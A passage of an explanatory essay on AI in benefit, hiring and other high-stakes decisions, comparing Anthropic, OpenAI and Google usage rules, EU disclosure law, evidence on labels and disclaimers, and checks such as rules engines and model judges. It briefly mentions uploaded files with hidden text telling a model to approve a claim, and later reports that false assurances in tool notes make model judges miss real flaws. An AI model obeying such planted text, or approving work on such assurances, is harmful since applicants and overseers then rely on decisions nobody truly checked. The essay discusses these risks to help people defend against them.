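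Anthropic gives no reason for treating favorable and unfavorable decisions differently, but there is a reasonable one. A wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, who may lose her home. A wrongful approval first costs the agency, which chose the system, can measure its losses and can better afford them. Review also takes time, and the delay harms people who are owed money. This would also explain why Anthropic does not exempt loans, which can ruin a borrower who should have been refused, or job offers and tenancies, where accepting one applicant usually means rejecting another.

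The argument is weaker for benefits than it first appears, because agencies reclaim overpayments and a favourable decision can later become a debt. If an applicant wrongly receives €600 a month for a year, the agency may demand back €7,200 that she has already spent on rent.

It can also be hard to tell whether an approval is wholly favourable. If Claude misreads a payslip and calculates an entitlement of €550 instead of €600, the system may record a full approval of €550, and neither the agency nor the applicant would have reason to check it. The exemption works as intended only when someone knows the correct amount independently of the model, for example from a fixed formula applied to verified data.

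Fraudsters want approvals, so automatic approval attracts them too. No person would review a forged document, or an uploaded file with hidden text instructing the model to approve. An agency that uses the exemption should at least verify documents by other means and have caseworkers check a random sample of approvals.

The law may also override the exemption. Canada's Level III requires a human decision even for approvals. In the EU, an approval-only system would still be high-risk, because Annex III covers granting a benefit as well as refusing one.

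### How the scope has moved since 2023

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) initially prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about people's creditworthiness, employability or eligibility for housing. It allowed legal, medical and financial advice to consumers if a qualified professional reviewed the content first and the business disclosed its use of AI.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, replaced those bans with a class of high-risk uses that were acceptable with review and disclosure. The change may have been smaller than it looks, since a decision that a professional reviews is arguably no longer automated. The seven categories were law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published media content. Public benefits did not have their own category.

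In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements for high-risk uses to "consumer-facing" outputs, excluding interactions between businesses. This limit suits a chatbot that gives tax advice, but it suits hiring poorly because a tool that ranks candidates shows its output to a recruiter and never to the candidates. The announcement named employment as a high-risk use, yet a software company selling such a tool to employers could have argued that the requirements didn't apply because it dealt only with other businesses.

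The current text avoids the problem by making the test whether Claude's recommendation advises or decides about a particular individual. It explicitly mentions ranking candidates. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that published media content is no longer on the list. The same test may explain this change, since a news article seldom decides anything about one person.

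Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that, according to Anthropic, the duties have not changed and the new policy only clarifies when they apply. Compared with the 2024 policy, that claim is roughly right for disclosure but less so for review. In 2024 the reviewer had to be "a qualified professional in that field". Now relevant training or experience is enough unless the law requires a licence, but the reviewer must have the power to change the output. The new policy also has an exemption for favourable decisions, which the 2024 policy lacked.

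### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google put their rules for high-stakes decisions in much shorter clauses.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes uses | Recommendations in eleven areas; six kinds of physical action | Actions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to services, in areas such as housing, employment, credit, medicine, migration and essential government services | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights, in areas such as employment, healthcare, finance, housing and social welfare |
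| Human involvement | Qualified person reviews before the advice or decision takes effect, with an exemption for some favourable decisions | Human review; a licensed professional for tools that give others advice requiring a licence | Human supervision |
| Telling the person affected | Required | No general duty, but a tool may not imply that the AI has professional credentials | Not part of the clause on automated decisions |
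| Examples of outright bans | Decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice; developing weapons | Social scoring; inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent |

OpenAI's clause covers more than recommendations. It applies to "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps", so it would require human review when the open assistant, use (d), changes a bank account, because that transaction can cut off access to an essential government service. Such a change does not clearly fall within any of Anthropic's eleven areas. On this point, OpenAI's clause gives better protection than Anthropic's list or the EU and Canadian rules for AI.

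OpenAI is less clear about use (c). Its policy bans evaluating or classifying individuals by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and gives profiling as an example. Read broadly, this ban could cover almost any assessment of an applicant's circumstances. But the same policy allows automation in essential government services with human review. An agency planning such a system should get OpenAI's interpretation in writing.

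OpenAI's rule on professional advice has become narrower. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes the October 2025 version as prohibiting the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The current version applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others. A start-up that sells automated tenancy advice without a lawyer therefore breaks the rule, but someone who asks ChatGPT about her own tenancy agreement does not.

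Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* requires human supervision only for decisions with a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights. It distinguishes favourable from unfavourable decisions much as Anthropic does, but it covers every field and doesn't define "detrimental". Supervision can also mean less than review, since a manager who watches weekly approval rates supervises a system without reading any of the cases.

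Like Anthropic, Google once had a less qualified prohibition. An earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* listed automated decisions in these fields as prohibited and did not mention supervision. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a separate family of medical models, still has that wording. A hospital that wants to use one of those models to help allocate treatment cannot tell from the clause alone whether supervision by a doctor would make the use acceptable.

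### Can the companies enforce these terms?

AI companies look for violations mainly in the traffic that passes through their own systems. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic has a team that monitors use, and its safeguards block some outputs as the model produces them. According to Rijo's comparison of the old and new rules, Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend a customer if it learned of a violation, but since November 2026 it has needed only to suspect one. It can also issue a warning or limit use instead.

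These methods suit violations that are visible in the text. A request for a fake statement from a candidate, for example, is recognisable as soon as someone makes it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is five conversations, if the rate holds for the whole sample.

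A provider cannot tell from a request whether a person will review the output. When a customer sends 300 CVs and asks for a ranking, the request looks the same whether a recruiter will study the result or a script will reject the bottom 250. The provider also cannot see whether anyone told the applicants that AI was used. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing emails, the deciding facts are outside the model's input.

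The published figures do not show whether, or how often, Anthropic has banned businesses for failing to provide a qualified reviewer. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half of 2025. About 3% of appeals succeeded, which could mean that the bans were accurate or that the appeals process is strict. The total number of bans covers violations of several sets of terms, including the rules on which countries may use Claude, and the report does not count high-risk uses separately.

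Providers could instead check customers before launch, as OpenAI once did. According to the changelog in OpenAI's policy, developers had to wait for approval of their applications until October 2022. OpenAI then dropped the wait and, two weeks later, the requirement to register applications. It now relies on monitoring for most uses, but requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement work and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Before approving a use, a provider could ask who the reviewer is, how many cases that person handles and what applicants are told. Asking every customer would take a lot of work, but asking only those in a short list of high-risk areas would be more manageable.

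The terms have some force even without inspections. A policy that names a use gives the deployer's lawyers and customers something to cite, as Cornelißen notes in advice to product teams. Anthropic's policy also holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, even when the agents act on their own. But it offers little to people affected by a deployer's decisions. A refused applicant can email Anthropic to report a harmful output, but the policy does not entitle her to an explanation or an appeal.

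Governments may also be able to negotiate different terms. Anthropic can sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to certain government customers' public mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners. Someone applying to a public benefits agency therefore cannot tell from the published policy which rules the agency has agreed to follow.

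This enforcement works only if the provider runs the model. A company that releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, lets others run it on their own machines. The company then sees no requests, has no account to suspend and cannot recall the copies. Google's medical models are available this way. If a clinic used one to refuse treatment automatically, Google would probably learn of it only from a patient, a journalist or a former employee, and its main remedy would be legal action over the licence. The EU's duties for high-risk systems would still apply to the clinic's system, and a regulator can demand records that Google never had.

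## When is disclosure enough, and when is no safeguard needed?

Most everyday work with language models falls outside both the EU's high-risk list and the AI companies' high-risk rules. Much of it needs no formal safeguard, because the person using the model can see an error, can fix it and bears the consequences if she doesn't. Disclosure alone is enough for fewer uses than the number of chatbot notices suggests, because in most experiments people who know they are dealing with AI respond to its arguments and advice much as they would have otherwise.

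### Why ordinary care is enough for a draft

Suppose an employee of the benefits agency has a model write up notes of a meeting she attended, as in use (a). She can spot mistakes because she was in the room, and correcting one takes seconds. She also has a reason to check, because if she misses a wrong date, she may turn up on the wrong day. A second reviewer would add a lot of work and catch few mistakes.

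Any of these conditions can fail on its own. Someone who asks for a translation into a language she can't read could easily correct an error, but she can't spot it. If an agent sends emails without showing them to its user first, she can see any errors afterwards but can't take them back. A landlord may notice that the model has added a nonexistent parking space to his advert and leave it in, because the tenant bears the loss.

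Doubt alone doesn't meet the first condition. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle false AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance. A user can suspect an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Ordinary care works when checking takes little effort and is likely to catch errors.

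### How a minimal-risk use drifts upward

A use can move into a higher risk class when a different person relies on the same text. Suppose a caseworker has a model summarise her phone call with an applicant, to save typing. Six weeks later she is on leave, and a colleague decides the claim from the summary. With the invented figures used earlier, the model makes 20 harmful errors in every 1,000 summaries, and a caseworker who was on the call notices 18 of them. The colleague can notice only errors that contradict something else in the file. If the colleague notices four of the 20, 16 go unnoticed instead of two, and applicants now bear the consequences.

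Under EU law, whether AI-generated text needs a label depends partly on who will read it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it needs no label. A newspaper that puts an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision on its website must label it, unless an editor has reviewed it. Text on an organisation's internal network doesn't count as published, so the phone summary could pass from one caseworker to another without needing a label. Using it to judge eligibility could still make the use high-risk, and under Article 25 might make the agency a provider, but someone has to notice the change in use first.

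The easiest safeguard is to label each summary with its purpose and source, so that a colleague who wants to base a decision on it knows to go back to the recording. The agency could also ask its teams every few months who reads the model's output and what they use it for.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the EU's main disclosure duties, all of which now apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

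| What the system does | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Build it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
| Generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Help with standard editing |
| Recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None for ordinary deployers |
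| Produces deepfakes | Deployer | Label them visibly | A lighter duty for evident art, satire or fiction |
| Produces text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | A person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Separate exceptions cover some systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

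A chatbot notice must be clear and appear by the start of the first interaction. The European Commission does not consider it enough to mention AI only in the terms and conditions, to call the chatbot an "assistant", or to post a general statement that services on a website use AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary where people are easier to mislead or may form an attachment, as with health or legal advice and AI companions. The exception for obvious cases applies only when there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with AI. A coding tool sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a public help desk does not, so the agency's chatbot in use (b) needs a notice even if most customers would guess that it is AI.

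The duty covers only direct interaction. If a caseworker has a model draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it herself, the applicant is corresponding with her, so Article 50 requires no notice.

Deployers must label deepfakes even if the provider has already marked them, because the provider's mark may be invisible to people. Deepfakes are images, audio or video made or altered by AI that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal purposes doesn't have to label it, even if they post it on social media. This exempts much of the material most likely to fool people, although other laws may forbid that material.

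The exemption for reviewed text requires human review and legal responsibility in place of a label. Suppose the agency publishes an AI-written page explaining new rent limits. The page needs no label if an official who knows the rules has checked the substance, including the facts, and the agency takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Correcting the spelling doesn't count as review, and the exemption no longer applies if a model rewrites the page after the official approves it. This is sensible because the page's accuracy depends more on the check than on who wrote the first draft. The weakness is that readers can't tell a reviewed page from one whose publisher ignored the law, because neither has a label.

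Complying with Article 50 doesn't make a use lawful. Deployers of high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people have a separate duty to tell those people that the system is being used. They can combine this with the Article 50 notice.

### Company rules and state laws on companion chatbots

Outside the EU, the AI companies' own rules still apply, such as Anthropic's notice requirement for public-facing chatbots. California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start and reminders every three hours for all users. Both states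 also require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the experimental evidence supports their decision not to rely on disclosure alone.

### Do AI labels change how people respond?

Telling people that a chatbot was AI and not human had no detectable effect in an experiment with 2,610 participants (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*). Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner with only the AI notice. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's also warned of harm to relationships and well-being. The two stronger banners lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but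 did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The conversations lasted only eight turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about reminders during a session of several hours.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a similar result for political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured their support for it on a 100-point scale before and after.

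| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label may have failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI. But an earlier experiment suggests that a label makes little difference even when people are unsure whether they are dealing with an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an argument for one of four policies. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest didn't know. Of those told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, but that group's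 views shifted about as much as the unlabelled group's. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval about −1.7 to 2.0).

The best argument for the notice is that it lets people decide whether to leave or ask for a human. These experiments didn't test that benefit, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds of conversation. A customer who doesn't want to discuss her debts with a machine benefits from the notice even if it doesn't change anyone's opinions. The deployer of a chatbot meant to persuade should also disclose that aim. Doing so halved the persuasive effect in the UK experiment, although the researchers caution that the benefit may fade as people get used to such notices.

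Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it, as *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when people added that a human had reviewed the output, but it fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. A deployer who expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason to stay silent, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

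A disclosure label can lower readers' trust without improving their judgement. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A label with that effect makes readers doubt the agency's accurate pages as much as its inaccurate ones.

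### Do disclaimers make people check?

A disclaimer is a warning that the output may be wrong or is no substitute for professional advice. Models now rarely attach one to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each of a series of models 500 medical questions, three times each, and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

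That fall is real, but it's easy to read too much into it. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the count excluded advice to see a doctor. The researchers used the models through their programming interfaces, so they didn't count any warnings that a chat app displays around the answer. The old disclaimers were also badly distributed across topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone.

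Disclaimers protect patients only if they change behaviour, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed ambiguous cases and then saw contrary advice attributed to ChatGPT, with or without a warning that it can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Even without the warning they ignored most of the advice, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

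Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result from a one-sentence disclaimer reminding people to verify the answer and adapt it to their own problem. Their 400 participants answered each question alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, the disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad. On estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans a jar held, it made them follow the advice less without improving their choices, possibly because a reader can recheck an argument step by step but can't count beans that are hidden from view. Each participant answered only two questions of each kind, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message.

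Adding detail to a disclaimer has limited benefit. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards describing the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But only people who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on the model. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it can't show whether the cards would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

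Specific instructions look more promising than general warnings. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct advice to verify the results, though people may not follow the advice they prefer. Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings. They cite one study in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. By that logic, the agency's chatbot should tell customers to check the appeal deadline in their decision letter. But if the agency knows that the chatbot gets deadlines wrong, it would do better to take them from a fixed table.

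### What a notice could not have done in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within that time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible even though the correct rule was elsewhere on its website.

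Given the date, the chatbot was probably not a modern language model, but the problem is the same. A banner identifying it as a machine would have met the purpose of Article 50 but would not have corrected the wrong 90-day claim. Even a customer who distrusted the chatbot would have had to find the right page, see that the two rules conflicted and work out which one applied. The airline could have prevented the loss far more easily by having the chatbot display the text of its fare policy.

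### When a notice is enough on its own

The agency can rely on disclosure alone for a chatbot or a piece of published content if all of the following hold:

- the main danger is that people will take a machine for a person, or synthetic material for a genuine record;
- they can act on the notice, for example by asking for a member of staff or leaving without losing anything;
- a wrong answer costs them little, or they can easily check it before they act on it;
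- the system has no persuasive aim that the notice leaves out;
- nobody uses the output to make a decision about them.

One way to test whether a notice is enough is to consider what happens to a customer who reads it, believes it and then gets a wrong answer. If the chatbot in use (b) gives her the wrong opening hours, she wastes a bus fare. If it tells her she has three months to appeal when she has one, she may lose her housing benefit, even though she knew she was talking to a machine. The agency can rely on a notice for questions like opening hours, but it needs to check the chatbot's answers to questions like appeal deadlines.

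## What can serve as an external arbiter, and when is one needed?

The benefits agency can use a table of dates copied from the regulations as its external arbiter for appeal deadlines. Other arbiters range from one line of arithmetic to a firm of professional testers, and they differ in which questions they can settle, how many errors they miss and how many correct outputs they delay.

### Why a model cannot certify its own output

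The easiest check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. This catches some errors, but a model that misread a payslip may misread it again, because it has the same training and usually the same text to work from.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that when an error that models could correct in someone else's text appeared in their own output, they failed to correct it 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%, so much of the problem is that models don't use an ability they already have. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models can be trained to check their own solutions much more accurately. Repeated checking is less promising. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), self-checking fixed more answers than it broke, but over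 successive rounds the models became worse at recognising answers that were already correct.

A model that agrees with itself may still be wrong. If it has the wrong income limit, for example, it can apply that limit, check the sum and confirm the result. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves most often also repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for scores on medical exam questions. This is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes, because the study covered only ten models, the link disappeared within any single model, and it depended heavily on one of the 12 tests. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's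 agreement with itself as evidence that it is right.

### What each kind of arbiter can decide

| Arbiter | What it can decide | What it misses | A use that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or calculation | Whether an output follows a rule that someone has written out exactly | False inputs; mistakes in the written rule | Checking a benefit amount against verified income |
| Database or source check | Whether a record or cited document exists and its details match | Whether the document supports the claim; anything the database lacks | Confirming that a regulation cited in a decision letter exists |
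| Test or proof checker | Whether software works on the cases tested, or provably meets its specification | Untested cases; a specification that differs from what people wanted | Checking the code that calculates entitlements |
| Second model as judge | Whether a text looks accurate, complete and relevant | Errors that both models make | Screening case summaries for omissions |
| Independent expert | Questions that need judgement | Errors in cases the expert has no time to read | Deciding whether a disability makes a case exceptional |
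| Outside testing firm | How a system behaves across many inputs | Individual errors after launch; later changes to the system | Testing a public chatbot before it opens |

The best argument for fixed rules comes from laws with exceptions to exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on 225 scenarios with rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 scenarios in one group correctly. In all seven failures, it rejected a case that qualified, and rerunning each failure ten times produced no correct answers. A prompt that warned the model about the problem reduced the wrong rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals.

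By April, most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. Newer models may well handle such rules correctly. The stronger argument for a rules engine is that its results stay the same until someone edits the rules. Simpson and his co-authors work for a company that builds such an engine. The engine's perfect score on the 225 scenarios is unsurprising because the expected answers came from the same formal rules. They also report that it beat three leading models on 949 cases from an independent legal benchmark, though they chose which nine of the benchmark's tasks to use.

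A rules engine moves the risk to whoever writes the rules and whoever supplies the facts. If a programmer forgets the exception for carers, the engine will refuse every carer. *ATA* (2025) therefore proposes translating insurance terms into logic before any claim arrives, so that experts can correct the translation, and warns that translating each new case as it arrives can introduce errors. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), by Malik, Singh and Azad, a model instead answers small factual questions about a contract, and a rules engine applies the company's policy to the answers. In use (c), recommending who is eligible, the agency could similarly use a model to find the income on a payslip, compare that figure with the employer's payroll record, and leave the calculation to ordinary code.

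Database checks can be unreliable when the records are messy. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five citation checkers on 104 references. They had manually confirmed that 71 were sound and 33 were invented or faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
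| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were useless on this sample. The references came from only three documents, and HalRef is designed for papers in one academic format, so it may do better on other documents. Many problems came from misreading PDFs and gaps in the databases. An agency that looks up numbered regulations in a complete official register would avoid most of them. Someone would still have to read the regulation, because a letter can cite a real regulation that does not support its claim.

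Software can be checked with tests and proof checkers. The agency can run its entitlement code on past cases with known correct amounts, but this tests only the situations in those cases. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, and such a proof can cover every possible input. *interwhen* (2026) has a model turn a written policy into a formal specification, then write a checking program in the proof language Lean and a proof that the program meets the specification. A person still has the difficult job of confirming that the specification matches the policy and that its rules do not conflict. If the law excludes child maintenance from income but the specification includes it, the payments will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

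### How many errors does a second check leave?

Suppose the agency's model handles 10,000 cases and makes errors in 400 of them (4%). A caseworker reviews every case and catches 60% of the errors, leaving 160. The agency then buys a second check advertised to catch 80% of errors.

The number of errors left is 400 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − c), where c is the share of the caseworker's misses that the second check catches. If the two checks miss errors independently, so that the caseworker's misses are no harder than other errors for the second check to catch, c is 80% and 32 errors remain. But the caseworker probably missed the hardest errors, such as a wrong figure that looks plausible. If c is only 40%, 96 errors remain, three times as many.

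In that second case, the advertised rate must have come from easier errors than the agency's. Even if the check caught all 240 errors that the caseworker caught, plus 64 that she missed, its total would be 304 of 400, or 76%. A buyer should therefore ask how well a check performs on errors that got past the existing reviewer. The agency could find out by running it on old cases whose errors were found only on appeal.

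False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose the check flags 5% of correct cases, and the agency applies it to all 10,000. It would flag 320 of the 400 errors (80%) and 480 of the 9,600 correct cases (5%). Three in five flags would be wrong, because correct cases outnumber errors by 24 to one. At ten minutes each, staff would spend 80 hours reviewing the false ones.

A smaller share of flags would be right if the check ran after the caseworker had corrected the errors she found. If the check's misses were independent of hers, it would raise 128 true flags and 492 false ones, so about one flag in five would be right. If it caught only 40% of the errors she missed, about one in nine would be right. One advantage of a calculation on verified data is that it raises hardly any false alarms, and an agency should use one wherever a rule is exact enough.

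### Do model judges make the same mistakes?

A language model used as a judge can assess almost any text, which no rule or database can do. Its value as an arbiter depends on whether it makes mistakes on different cases from the model it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. When one model graded the others, it scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

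Adding more judges does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The main test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

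Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Simulated panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the models.

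Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong when it differed from the majority's answer, and deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. That may exaggerate the models' errors. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 votes. The exact number may not carry over to benefit claims, but the agency should not treat unanimous agreement among models as proof that they are right.

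Checkers with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. When one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model saved money but never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of the shared "errors" may arise because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Even so, if both checks in the benefits example were models, 96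 remaining errors would be a safer guess than 32.

### What can shift a judge's verdict?

Judges often see more than the answer, such as the first model's account of its reasoning or notes from other software. Either can change the verdict even when the answer stays the same.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all the customer's criteria or broke exactly one, and the models were always shown a review that revealed the problem. They were also given varying amounts of detail about how the recommendation was made, from none to a step-by-step report claiming that every criterion had been verified. Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. However, more detail led some models to reject more good recommendations.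 The worst went from rejecting 58% of them to rejecting 96%, while two Anthropic models changed much less.

The reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Adding labels was a simple partial remedy, reducing the worst judge's false rejections from 96% to 65%. Without labels, a detailed account reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero across the five judges, but raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of all outputs are wrong, this trade is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. At the agency's 4% error rate, it would have to be about 360 times as harmful. These errors were easy to see, however, and a persuasive account might still lead a judge to miss a subtler one.

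Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that false assurances can make judges miss errors. In 16,572 audits, eleven model configurations checked computer code for security flaws using notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which Liu and Gao had made false. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. A false warning that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models usually looked for the check and found it.

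The models failed mainly because they did not check the assurances. When Liu and Gao asked one model to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. Giving it those results before the audit raised its accuracy by 12 points when it was shown false assurances. A second model gained six points, which could have been chance. Telling the models in the audit prompt to be sceptical did not reliably help. If the agency's case files say "income verified", the agency should have a separate step compare the income with a payroll record before any judge reads the file.

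### Should a judge screen outputs or approve them?

These results support using a model judge to decide which cases a caseworker should look at first, but not to give final approval to a high-risk decision. A caseworker who checks a wrongly flagged case loses some time, but if the judge wrongly approves a refusal, nobody looks at it again until the applicant appeals. The judge's confidence may not help anyone find its mistakes. The worst judge in the restaurant experiment reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

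Supporters of model judges can reply that these judges are cheap, work without fatigue and keep improving. The most expensive of the three language models that Rao and Callison-Burch mainly tested cost about $20 for all 5,003 judgments. People are also an imperfect standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. That comparison covered just ten pairs of reports.

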